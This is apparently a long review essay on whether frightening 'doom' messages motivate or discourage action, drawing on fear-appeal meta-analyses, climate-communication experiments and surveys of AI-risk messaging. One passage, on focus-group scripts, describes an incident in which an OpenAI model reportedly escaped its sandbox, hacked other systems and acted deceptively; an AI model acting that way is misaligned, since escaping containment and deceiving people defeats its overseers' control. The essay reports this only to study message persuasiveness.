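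*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), by Witte and Mike Allen, found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones did. Strong fear combined with high efficacy seemed to change behaviour most, as the model predicts. Bigsby and Albarracín converted the original figures in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022). They reported an effect on behaviour of 0.26 for statements that the recommended action works and 0.25 for statements that people are able to take it. They also point out that Witte and Allen tested the combination of fear and efficacy with an ordinary statistical method, not one designed for meta-analysis. Witte and Allen counted a message as high in efficacy if it contained either kind of statement, so their result can't show whether people need both.

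Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok used much stricter criteria in *Threatening communication* (2013). They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, not just intentions. Only six studies qualified. Threat and efficacy each affected behaviour only when the other was high. The effect of threat was 0.31 when efficacy was high, but 0.11 overall, which could easily have been due to chance.

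*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest of these meta-analyses, combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and measured attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it didn't, which is still clearly positive. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals made people do worse on average.

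Some of their other results bear on doom scenarios. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages worked no better or worse than moderately frightening ones. Messages that emphasised how severe a harm was, without stressing that the audience was at risk, improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Fear appeals also worked about twice as well for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, as for repeated ones, and slowing down AI will probably take years of repeated action.

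Bigsby and Albarracín then separated the two kinds of efficacy, using 158 comparisons. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the recommended action works, and 0.18 when they didn't mention whether it works. Telling people that they were able to take the action (self-efficacy) made almost no difference, with an effect of 0.29 when this was included and 0.31 when it wasn't. This fits poorly with Witte's model, which requires both kinds of efficacy. But only one of the 84 papers had varied self-efficacy by itself, so they couldn't test its effect well. Telling people that they can do something may also have little effect if they already know it.

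### Whether fear without efficacy backfires

The researchers broadly agree that a frightening message should come with a remedy, but they disagree about what happens when it doesn't. The invented percentages below show the main possibilities, assuming that 10 percent of people would act without any message.

| Message | Threat and efficacy add | Threat and efficacy multiply | Fear alone backfires |
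|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Remedy only | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Threat only | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Threat and remedy | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If the effects of threat and efficacy add, a scenario like *AI 2027* is useful without recommendations and would be more useful with them. If the effects multiply, the scenario achieves nothing until somebody supplies a remedy. If fear alone backfires, publishing the scenario before the recommendations could have done harm in the meantime.

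In Peters and his co-authors' result, threat and efficacy appear to multiply. Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude from theirs that fear without efficacy works less well but doesn't backfire. That seems right on average, but their figures don't show whether threat and efficacy add or multiply. If the comparison group received no message, people who heard about both the threat and the remedy differed from it in two ways, and the effect of 0.43 includes whatever the remedy did by itself. That effect is about twice the 0.21 for fear alone, which is also the ratio that simple addition produces in the table. An experiment needs all four groups to distinguish addition from multiplication, and few experiments have them.

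Averages can also hide individual studies in which a message backfired. In a message about bulimia, Smalec and Klingle told some people that getting help would be easy and others that it would probably be pretty difficult. Tannenbaum and colleagues list an effect of 1.40 for the encouraging version and −0.60 for the discouraging one, as Witte would expect, but each figure rests on only 22 people. In an experiment about exercise by Wurtele and Maddux, fear with no efficacy message had an effect of 1.42, while adding only a message that people were able to exercise reduced it to −0.11. With samples this small, either pattern could be due to chance.

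The discouraging version in the bulimia experiment told people that the remedy would be hard, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a message omits the remedy. Bigsby and Albarracín analysed discouraging messages separately. Messages that cast doubt on whether the recommended action works still had a positive average effect of 0.23, and those that cast doubt on both kinds of efficacy had an effect of 0.17. These figures come from only 17 and 8 comparisons, partly because researchers consider it unethical to discourage people from protecting their health. *AI 2027* is closer to these messages than to one that leaves out the remedy, since it shows protests, Congress and arms control overtures mostly failing.

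Witte's critics still doubt that fear appeals are a good idea at all. Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues concluded in *Sixty years of fear appeal research* (2014) that the experimental evidence counts against using threatening health information. Peters and Kok co-wrote that paper, so it doesn't independently confirm their meta-analysis. Kok and others reopened the argument in 2018, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes the many replies that followed. Among public health organisations, the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

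Some of this disagreement is about what counts as success. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference between a tetanus flipchart with frightening material and one without it. Long-term effects are also hard to judge, because only about one sample in nine in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection measured outcomes more than two weeks after the message. The rest would miss anyone who became active for a fortnight and then dropped out.

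Fear is central to the model, but there is also little direct evidence about it. Tannenbaum and colleagues had measures of how afraid people were for only 71 of their 248 samples. Most experiments compare a frightened group with a less frightened one, and they usually suggest that more fear is at least as persuasive as less. But Bigsby and Albarracín cite newer studies that followed changes in fear within the same person and found a curve, much as Janis had suggested. A person who reads a long scenario for an hour may pass through several levels of fear, and experiments that compare separate groups can't show how she responds as her fear changes.

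Popova's 2012 review of research on the model, which Bigsby and Albarracín cite, found that none of its twelve formal propositions had received unequivocal support and that a few had never been explicitly tested. Popova also questioned the assumptions that the beliefs simply add up, that a threshold separates one response from another, and that the audience's existing state doesn't matter. The advice to give people a remedy has better support than Witte's account of their psychological response when they don't get one.

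### A danger that nobody can avert alone

Most of these experiments concerned actions that people can take for themselves. Sunscreen, for example, protects you whether or not your neighbours wear it. Witte quotes the risk communication expert Peter Sandman, who said that solving the radon problem "offends no industry and costs no jobs" and takes individual rather than government action. Delaying superintelligence would offend an industry, eliminate jobs and require government action, and nobody can protect only their own household from an AI takeover.

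There is some evidence that fear appeals have less effect when the problem is shared. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06 for messages about the environment or society, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who included attitudes as an outcome, found 0.24 for a similar category. The 0.06 and 0.24 figures each come from fewer than fifteen samples, and the topics differ in other ways, so the lack of a private remedy may not explain the gap. Experiments on climate messages and AI warnings are better evidence about those subjects.

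The lack of a private remedy also makes it hard to measure efficacy. Suppose a scenario ends by asking people to write to their representative. A reader might rate her self-efficacy at 7, because nearly everyone can write a letter, but the response efficacy of one letter at 1. If the scenario recommends an international treaty instead, she might rate its response efficacy at 6 but her own ability to bring it about at 1. Her efficacy averages 4 for the letter and 3.5 for the treaty. Both averages look moderate, even though she sees no way to make the world safer in either case.

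The reader would need collective efficacy, the belief that a group acting together can reduce the danger, to think her letter could help bring about the treaty. She would have to believe that enough other people will write, that governments will respond to them, and that rival countries will keep to an agreement. *AI 2027* gives her little reason to believe any of this. A story in which public pressure worked might raise her collective efficacy without making superintelligence seem less dangerous.

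Collective efficacy may not be enough to make her act. If she thinks the campaign will win without her, she has as little reason to write as if she thought it was bound to lose. She has to believe that her own contribution could matter, which is most plausible when a campaign is small or the result is close. A member of a ten-person group trying to persuade one undecided legislator has more reason to feel useful than someone signing a petition that has a million signatures.

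The social psychologist Martijn van Zomeren and his colleagues argue that people join protests and campaigns partly because they believe their group can succeed, but also because they identify with the group and feel angry about an injustice. Much of the evidence is correlational, and taking part may itself make people more confident. Still, it suggests that someone could join a campaign about AI without being very hopeful, because her friends are in it or because she is angry that a few companies are risking everyone's lives.

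Witte suggested that people living next door to a nuclear reactor might control their fear through "angry protests", and described people in this state as lashing out at those they blame for the threat. Treating anger as a way of controlling fear makes sense if the anger stops someone from wearing sunscreen. But if companies are creating the danger and governments can regulate them, protesting against those companies may be one of the few ways an ordinary person can affect the danger. A researcher who used Witte's categories to study AI could count the most active opponents of superintelligence as people who were merely managing their feelings. Tannenbaum and colleagues also note that frightening messages can arouse anger, and that anger may account for some of the messages' effects.

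Fear control also does not quite capture the despair that Huang and other critics have in mind. Witte measured fear control by asking whether people wanted to avoid the subject, thought the message was exaggerated, or felt manipulated. Someone who reads *AI 2027* and concludes that everyone is doomed may have none of these reactions, and may believe every word and think about it constantly. Witte's theory does allow for a person who says that it's too late, but an experiment that used only Witte's questions could miss a fatalist who took the threat seriously.

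Researchers who use the model also assume that they can tell which response is right. An AI executive frightened by a scenario may decide that it is safest for his own careful company to build superintelligence first. He would score high on all four of the model's measures, because he believes that the threat is serious and likely to affect him, that building first would reduce it, and that his company can do it. Researchers would therefore predict danger control, and if building first were the recommended action, they would count his decision as a success. Whether his decision reduces the danger depends on whether he is right about AI, and a questionnaire about his beliefs can't measure that.

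Bigsby and Albarracín advise writers of fear appeals to always state that the recommended action works. This is easy for a tetanus vaccine, but an honest writer on AI can't promise that a treaty would work, still less that one letter would produce a treaty. She could say that she thinks a treaty would make a catastrophe less likely, and that a few hundred letters might persuade a legislator to support one. This is a much weaker assurance than most health campaigns can offer, and the meta-analyses don't show how much it would help someone already frightened.

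## What doom messages did in climate communication

Of the risks on which researchers have tested doom messages with large numbers of people, climate change is the most similar to AI risk. Like an AI takeover, it threatens everyone, and no household can avert it alone. People also argue about the messages in the same way. *Can you picture it* (Troy et al., 2025) describes a dispute between scholars who think frightening messages make the problem look insurmountable and leave people helpless, and scholars who think people become complacent unless they feel threatened.

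The dangers of climate change and AI also differ. Climate change unfolds over decades and shows up in temperature records, whereas readers of *AI 2027* have to take the sudden acceleration it describes on trust. Most people have heard of wind power and carbon taxes, even if they dislike them, but few could name a policy that would make superintelligence safe. Climate damage also increases with warming, so further effort helps even if the world misses a target of 1.5 degrees, because 1.8 is still better than 2.5. Human extinction does not vary in degree, although its probability can be higher or lower.

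All this should make fatalism about climate easier to resist than fatalism about AI. If a doom message discourages people about climate, a similar one about AI would probably discourage them at least as much. But if a message gets people to act on climate, a similar one about AI might fail because they wouldn't know what to do.

### The early case against fear

*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two studies of how people respond to pictures and symbols of climate change. Frightening images attracted attention, but fear was generally a poor way to get people personally engaged. Nonthreatening images that connected the issue to everyday concerns tended to engage people most. Researchers have cited the paper more than 1,200 times, often to support the view that doom makes people feel helpless. But the studies used images, not long arguments or stories, and examined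 people's sense of engagement, which may not match what they go on to do. A photograph of a drowned city also comes with no recommendation, so the lack of a remedy, rather than fear, may have kept people from engaging.

In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Feinberg and Willer proposed that dire climate messages might backfire by threatening many people's belief that the world is basically just and orderly. Climate change will harm children who did nothing to cause it, which is hard to reconcile with that belief. Feinberg and Willer argued that people may protect the belief by deciding that the danger isn't real, which leaves them with less reason to act.

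Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows* reports on a study with two experiments. In one, some volunteers read a message about global warming that ended in doom, and others read one that described new technology for reducing emissions. The doom version made readers more sceptical about global warming, especially those who believed strongly in a just world, while the positive version made that group less sceptical. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, describe both versions as dire and say that the difference was whether the problem looked solvable. On that reading, the experiment supports telling people about remedies but provides little evidence about whether to frighten them, though people often cite it as a reason to tone down the danger.

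The other experiment had only 45 volunteers. Feinberg and Willer first gave half of them a task designed to strengthen their belief in a just world, then showed everyone two videos from an environmental charity. In one, a train speeds towards a small girl, and in the other, anxious children imitate a ticking clock. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that scepticism was 29 percent higher among those with the strengthened belief. Everyone watched the same videos, so this experiment can't show that a hopeful video would have worked better.

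Feinberg and Willer later agreed, with their co-authors, that the original studies had too few participants to give reliable results. In 2021 they proposed to repeat them with 6,860 people. Both also worked on a broader test of popular climate messages, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). The team first repeated earlier work on three highly cited strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that they were persuasive. It then tested the ten most cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes, so a doom message that fails to increase them isn't unusual.

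Scepticism is also a form of fear control rather than fatalism, so *Apocalypse Soon?* would be a better guide to readers who dismiss *AI 2027* as science fiction than to those who despair over it.

### A doom message in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of a doom message so far. The study randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short exercises or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. The doom exercise told people that climate change was happening faster than scientists had thought and would hit harder, and that anyone who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". It described how bad climate change could get but not whether anyone could prevent that, so it tested fear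 more directly than it tested inevitability framing.

The result depends heavily on the outcome measured. After the doom message, willingness to share climate information on social media rose by 12.1 percent, more than after any other exercise, and it rose even among people who didn't generally believe in climate change. The information was a tip that cutting out meat and dairy at two meals in three could reduce the emissions from a person's food by 60 percent. Agreeing to post something takes little effort, but frightened people who pass on advice about what to do aren't behaving much like fatalists.

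The team also asked about support for nine policies, such as carbon taxes and better public transport. None of the eleven exercises clearly reduced average support. But the doom message appeared to lower support among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, up to about 65 on a scale from 0 to 100. (The researchers estimated these starting beliefs statistically because they hadn't asked people beforehand.) These people were a minority, since the average belief was almost 86. A writer warning about superintelligence probably faces a much larger share of doubters. Writing a letter to a child who would read it as an adult raised policy support most, by 2.6 points. Reading about successful collective action, including the effort to restore the ozone layer, also raised it.

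Finally, participants could do a tedious task to have real trees planted. They searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and each completed page paid for one tree, up to eight. People who had read the doom message appeared to plant fewer trees than the control group. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the message may have made planting a tree seem futile against such an enormous problem, as critics of doom scenarios would predict.

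The doom message may instead have reduced tree planting because it took up people's time. Three other exercises also appeared to reduce tree planting, including the letter to a child and an invitation to work together, neither of which seems likely to cause despair. These four exercises took the longest. Suppose that people set aside 15 minutes for the whole survey, spend 5 on the questions and need 1 minute for each page of numbers. Someone who only glanced at the Dickens text has time for all eight pages, while someone who spent five minutes on an exercise has time for five, however hopeful she feels. Some of the negative effects remained when the team adjusted for time, so this may not be the full explanation, but it makes the tree-planting results poor evidence that doom causes despair.

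Members of the team were less careful in a popular article on Resilience. They imagined someone who concludes that we're all doomed, buys a Hummer, lies on the couch on election day and posts catastrophic memes, and they wrote that this was "pretty much what we found". But they hadn't measured voting or car purchases, and the post people agreed to share was a tip about meat.

A linked study offers a better reason for modesty. Academics and members of the public tried to forecast the American results. The academics did better than the public on beliefs and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting. Huang and Kokotajlo both make a harder prediction, about what a much longer text will lead people to do over several years.

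### Complacency and preventable futures

*The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024), an opinion piece in Undark, says that hope has become something of a mantra in climate communication and suggests that this may be why many climate scientists keep their grim views to themselves. The best evidence that hope can backfire comes from *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016). The world's carbon emissions had stopped growing in 2014 for the first time in 40 years, and Hornsey and Fielding used this news to give 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Compared with the pessimistic message, the optimistic one made climate change seem less of a personal risk and caused less distress. It also motivated people less to help reduce emissions, and did not make them feel more able to do so.

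This is a problem for anyone who thinks a doom scenario only needs some hope added to it. But the optimistic message was that things were already improving, which gives people a reason to relax. A message that things will improve only if people act doesn't give them that reason. For AI, the first kind of message would be like an announcement that the big companies have their safety problems under control, and the second would be like a campaign for a treaty. Hornsey and Fielding tested only the first kind, and they measured motivation, not what people did afterwards.

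They also surveyed 574 people and found that negative emotions about climate change were strongly related to wanting to act and feeling able to. Hope was much more weakly related to both. So distressed people aren't usually the ones who have given up. That doesn't prove that distress motivates them, because people who care about a problem tend to read more about it and may well become distressed as a result.

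The experimental evidence that fear produces activists is weaker. A 2018 experiment found that a threatening message about climate change made young adults more inclined towards activism. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, by Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, reports that the same researchers couldn't reproduce the effect when they repeated the experiment with the same materials and similar people.

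*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for people who write bleak scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 exercises or to a control group that did nothing. In four of the exercises, people imagined either themselves or a fictional character living in the future, and wrote about it in detail. The future was either a bad one that could follow if the world failed to deal with climate change, or a good one that could follow if it acted. Roughly 375 people did each version.

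In the experiment, people's intentions to act increased most when they imagined themselves in the bad future. This applied to individual actions, such as driving less, and collective ones, such as volunteering and contacting representatives. Imagining a fictional character in the bad future had a smaller effect, and neither version of the good future had a clear effect. People who imagined themselves in the bad future also became more afraid and angrier, and Sinclair and colleagues think the anger may be part of why it worked.

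The exercise presented those bad futures as preventable, which they were. In the terms used for AI scenarios, people imagined a conditional forecast. The result is therefore good evidence that communicators need not avoid describing catastrophe, but it doesn't indicate whether a seemingly inevitable catastrophe would motivate anyone. To test that, Sinclair and colleagues would have needed to ask another group to imagine the same flood or heatwave as something that would happen whatever anyone did.

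The research measured intentions, which people often abandon. Other researchers also questioned whether the results applied beyond people who already believed in climate change. In *Reply to Loh and Ren*, Sinclair et al. (2025) say they have since reproduced some of the effects in nationally representative samples that included climate change deniers, and found no backfiring. They agree that finding what works for doubters remains an important goal.

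### Whether fatalism causes inaction or excuses it

None of these experiments was designed to measure fatalism, and the belief scale that Vlasceanu and colleagues used would have hidden it. One of their four statements was that action is necessary to avoid a global catastrophe. A fatalist might well reject this because she thinks the catastrophe is unavoidable. If she rated it 0 and the other three 100, she would average 75, within the range the researchers called "true believers".

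Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021) asked about doom more directly in *Climate anxiety in children and young people*, a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-six percent agreed that humanity is doomed, but they could have meant different things. Some may have thought that nothing would help. Others may have thought that governments could do plenty to help but wouldn't, which is a good reason to join a protest. Others may just have been expressing a strong feeling.

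Suppose a survey found that people who call climate change hopeless do less about it. They might have stopped trying because they despair, or they might not want to try and use hopelessness as a respectable excuse. You couldn't tell which from their answers, because both groups would say the same thing. But they might respond differently if they were persuaded that it wasn't too late. A woman who gave up campaigning because she thought the cause was lost might come back, while a man who doesn't want to give up flying might start talking about China's power stations instead.

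Distinguishing them requires changing the belief and seeing whether behaviour follows. Sinclair and colleagues came close to this with some of their exercises, which taught people how much various actions would reduce emissions. People became more convinced that the actions would help if many others took them too, but they were no more inclined to take the actions themselves. Imagining themselves in a bad future made people more inclined to act without convincing them that their actions would do any more good.

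That suggests that doubts about whether action works weren't holding most of these people back, which favours the "excuse" explanation. The evidence isn't decisive, however, since most of them presumably weren't fatalists to begin with.

 It says little about the woman who gave up campaigning.

Doom messages can matter even when people use them only as an excuse. A widely shared story of doom may make inaction easier to defend for people who would be embarrassed to admit they can't be bothered.

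### Readers of climate fiction

Novels are a closer match for *AI 2027* than the messages in these experiments, which took a few minutes to read. In *The Influence of Climate Fiction*, the literary scholar Matthew Schneider-Mayerson (2018) surveyed 161 Americans who had read at least one of 19 works of climate fiction. These readers were younger, more liberal and more concerned about climate change than people who hadn't read any. The books reminded them how serious the problem was and helped them imagine living through it. But some came to associate climate change with intensely negative emotions, which Schneider-Mayerson thought could put people off engaging with it. What readers did next also depended on which actions they had already heard about elsewhere.

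This fits the worry about publishing a scenario before its recommendations. Someone who finishes a bleak novel about drought can fall back on years of advice about cars and solar panels, but a reader of *AI 2027* has much less advice to draw on. However, the survey relied on people's own accounts of books they had chosen to read, so it can't separate the effect of the books from differences in who chooses to read them.

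In a later experiment, *Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (2020), Schneider-Mayerson and several colleagues had people read either a short story about climate change or an unrelated one. The climate stories had small positive effects on readers' beliefs and attitudes immediately afterwards, but these were no longer statistically detectable a month later. A single story may therefore have less effect than its author or its critics expect, at least when readers don't discuss it. *AI 2027*, by contrast, had the advantage of being discussed and argued about for months, including on podcasts.

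That experiment didn't compare a bleak story with a hopeful one. Brandi Morris and colleagues came closer by giving 200 Americans a text about climate change with either an optimistic or a pessimistic ending. Reynolds (2020) reports in *Climate change appeals may be more effective when they’re pessimistic* that the pessimistic endings seemed to engage people more. The volunteers read a short text online, which is very different from following a story month by month to the end of the world. A pessimistic ending can also convince readers that the characters could have prevented it, and then it needn't encourage fatalism.

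## What experiments on AI risk messages have found

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on warnings about AI than on warnings about climate change, and most of the AI experiments used texts that take only a few minutes to read. The one closest to the dispute over doom scenarios is in Johanna Roniger's MSc dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. The fear article dealt only with these dangers. The hope article was more optimistic and described promising efforts to reduce them, while the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

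The fear article raised perceived risk the most. In the control group, 2 percent of people rated the existential risk from AI as "extremely high", the top of a seven-point scale. Among readers of the fear article, 9 percent did, and the share choosing "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. The mixed article had a smaller effect and the hope article the smallest. But people found the fear article less credible, which partly offset the effect of frightening them.

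Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Readers of all three articles were more in favour than the control group. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three could easily have been due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, the study would probably have missed a true difference of 0.15 standard deviations. Readers of the hope article found it more credible and were more convinced that regulation would work, which seems to explain at least part of the result. This fits the advice from health research to tell people that the remedy works. But Roniger didn't vary belief that regulation would work separately from the rest of the article, so she can't show that this belief caused the support. The hope article didn't gain support by sparing readers fear, since people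 who felt more afraid supported regulation more.

Readers of the fear article were more supportive of regulation than the control group, which counts against the simplest version of the critics' worry, that fear without a remedy backfires. However, unlike *AI 2027*, the article didn't show remedies failing.

Support for a six-month pause in some AI development was also highest after the fear article. People who felt afraid were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to. The result for hope recalls Hornsey and Fielding's finding that good news about emissions made people less motivated to cut them. The fear and hope articles both slightly increased people's intentions to read more about AI risk and to start a conversation about it in the next six months, so the frightened readers didn't, on the whole, say they wanted to avoid the subject.

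Roniger asks people to interpret these results with caution. It was her first study of the kind, and she had one summer to write it up. She says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and struggled to choose between statistical methods. She also used only one article for each emotional tone. Several would have been a better test, because if a single article contained a clearer example or a clumsy paragraph, readers might have responded to that instead of the fear or hope. She wrote all three articles herself to keep them comparable and asked people which emotions they had felt, but those who reported fear may have been worried before they started reading.

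### Extinction compared with other harms

Some campaigners doubt that they should talk to the public about extinction at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times.

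Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction scored lowest. According to the abstract, extinction did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second last in most groups and fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against each other but can't show whether any of them works. Suppose 10 percent of people would sign a petition without seeing a message, 25 percent after one about extinction, and 30 percent after one about jobs. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message despite more than doubling the signatures. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk isn't an effective theme for engaging the public, but they couldn't know that without a group that saw no message. Their ranking is compatible with Roniger's result, because she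 compared her articles with a control group and they compared extinction with jobs.

A theme's score could also depend heavily on one sentence. The average for mental health fell sharply because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore". The other two messages on that theme scored neutral.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why messages about extinction might fail to engage people. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to relate to dangers unconnected to their own experience. The first reason doesn't fit the evidence very well. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, but messages about them did better than messages about extinction. The paper's best example of a story that raised public interest in regulating AI also involves a death, the suicide of a teenager who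 had been talking to a chatbot. The third reason, that AI takeover is too abstract, seems more plausible.

Their second reason applies directly to *AI 2027*. They think people who can't picture exponential growth find the scenario unrealistic and dismiss it. This dismissal differs from the despair Huang described.

It is also unclear whether the winning theme, jobs, produces political action. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports on a survey of 2,440 American adults in which forecasts that AI would arrive sooner made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but hardly changed their support for retraining programmes and a universal basic income. Telling people that something is coming sooner may therefore do little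 by itself to change support for policies, although the survey was about automation, not catastrophe.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is a more thorough test of Marcus's objection that doom scenarios distract from present harms. It reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. A control group saw no headlines. Each of the other groups saw five headlines with opening lines on one topic: existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

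The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But people still thought immediate harms were more likely, and there was no consistent sign that reading about extinction made them care less about those harms. There was a hint of this in the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, about three will usually look significant by chance even if all are false. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, and it didn't recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

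That is fairly good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that this evidence doesn't settle whether such talk diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Those depend on a few officials and donors, whom a survey of the public would mostly miss.

### Making a remote danger believable

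Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm ran with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a message. The July script said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

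For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says that the change made the message considerably more persuasive, and that warnings about future dangers no longer sounded like fearmongering. If people turned away from reminders of death, a more believable threat should have put them off, so this result also favours the view that abstractness was the obstacle.

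This evidence is weak, however, because Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or any scores, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, the August version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it described AI as dehumanising, whereas the July version had said AI was making people dumber. The August participants may also have differed from the July ones in ways unrelated to the script.

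After describing the threat, the script presented specific policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis, and tighter export controls on chips. Participants in the first round supported all six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. So a campaigner who wants these policies may not need to frighten people about extinction, at least if they have just heard about AI's effects on jobs and children. But because Engagious presented the policies after the threat, its tests can't show how people would have reacted to the Hugging Face story alone.

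Some participants doubted that the remedies would work. Several liberals thought that companies would flout the rules or that government would enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, although people usually use the same worry to argue for racing.

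A story about one person can also make a danger more vivid. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Some versions followed an individual victim and others gave statistics about the scale of the problem. All the versions raised readers' concern, and those about individuals raised it slightly more.

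Ward's team also asked how controllable the risk seemed, but perceived control explained almost none of the advantage of stories about individuals. Those stories worked because people found them more vivid. The most compelling one was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only story set in an invented future, while the others were based on news reports. A danger that hasn't happened yet can evidently seem vivid if the story gives it a particular victim, although a single poisoning is much easier to picture than the end of humanity.

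*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that helps people write scenarios set in their own lives. The system takes a few facts about a person's life, writes an opening, generates possible developments, and suggests phrases while the person writes the rest. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, one group used the system to write about having to wait 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. In another, with 894 people, one group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared these groups with people who read an expert's story on the same topic and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

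Writing about their own lives made people feel closer to the risk than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. But attitudes to policy changed by very different amounts. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, and support for science funding by only 0.16. Compared with unrelated writing, the effect on support for science funding was too small to distinguish from chance. (The expert's story about science funding was also about a girl whose cancer researchers had cured, so that comparison pits a personal setback against somebody else's good news.)

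None of this concerned AI doom. If the results carry over, a reader who imagined an AI takeover reaching her own town would feel the danger more closely than a reader of *AI 2027*, which mostly follows a president and a chief executive. It is much harder to say whether she would then support a treaty, because Ashkinaze and colleagues chose risks with fairly obvious remedies, namely paying for training and protecting satellites. If she thinks nobody can prevent the disaster, feeling close to it might only make her more miserable.

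### Newcomers and people in the field

In the science-funding experiment, personalised writing changed policy attitudes mainly among people who knew little about the subject. A survey at Harvard suggests something similar about AI. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned people who attended Soares's talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions and counterarguments from Kestin for about 35 minutes and questions from the audience for another 13.

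About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people didn't change their estimate, but of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The table shows these results by how much people already knew about the subject, leaving out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

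| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (by their own description) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

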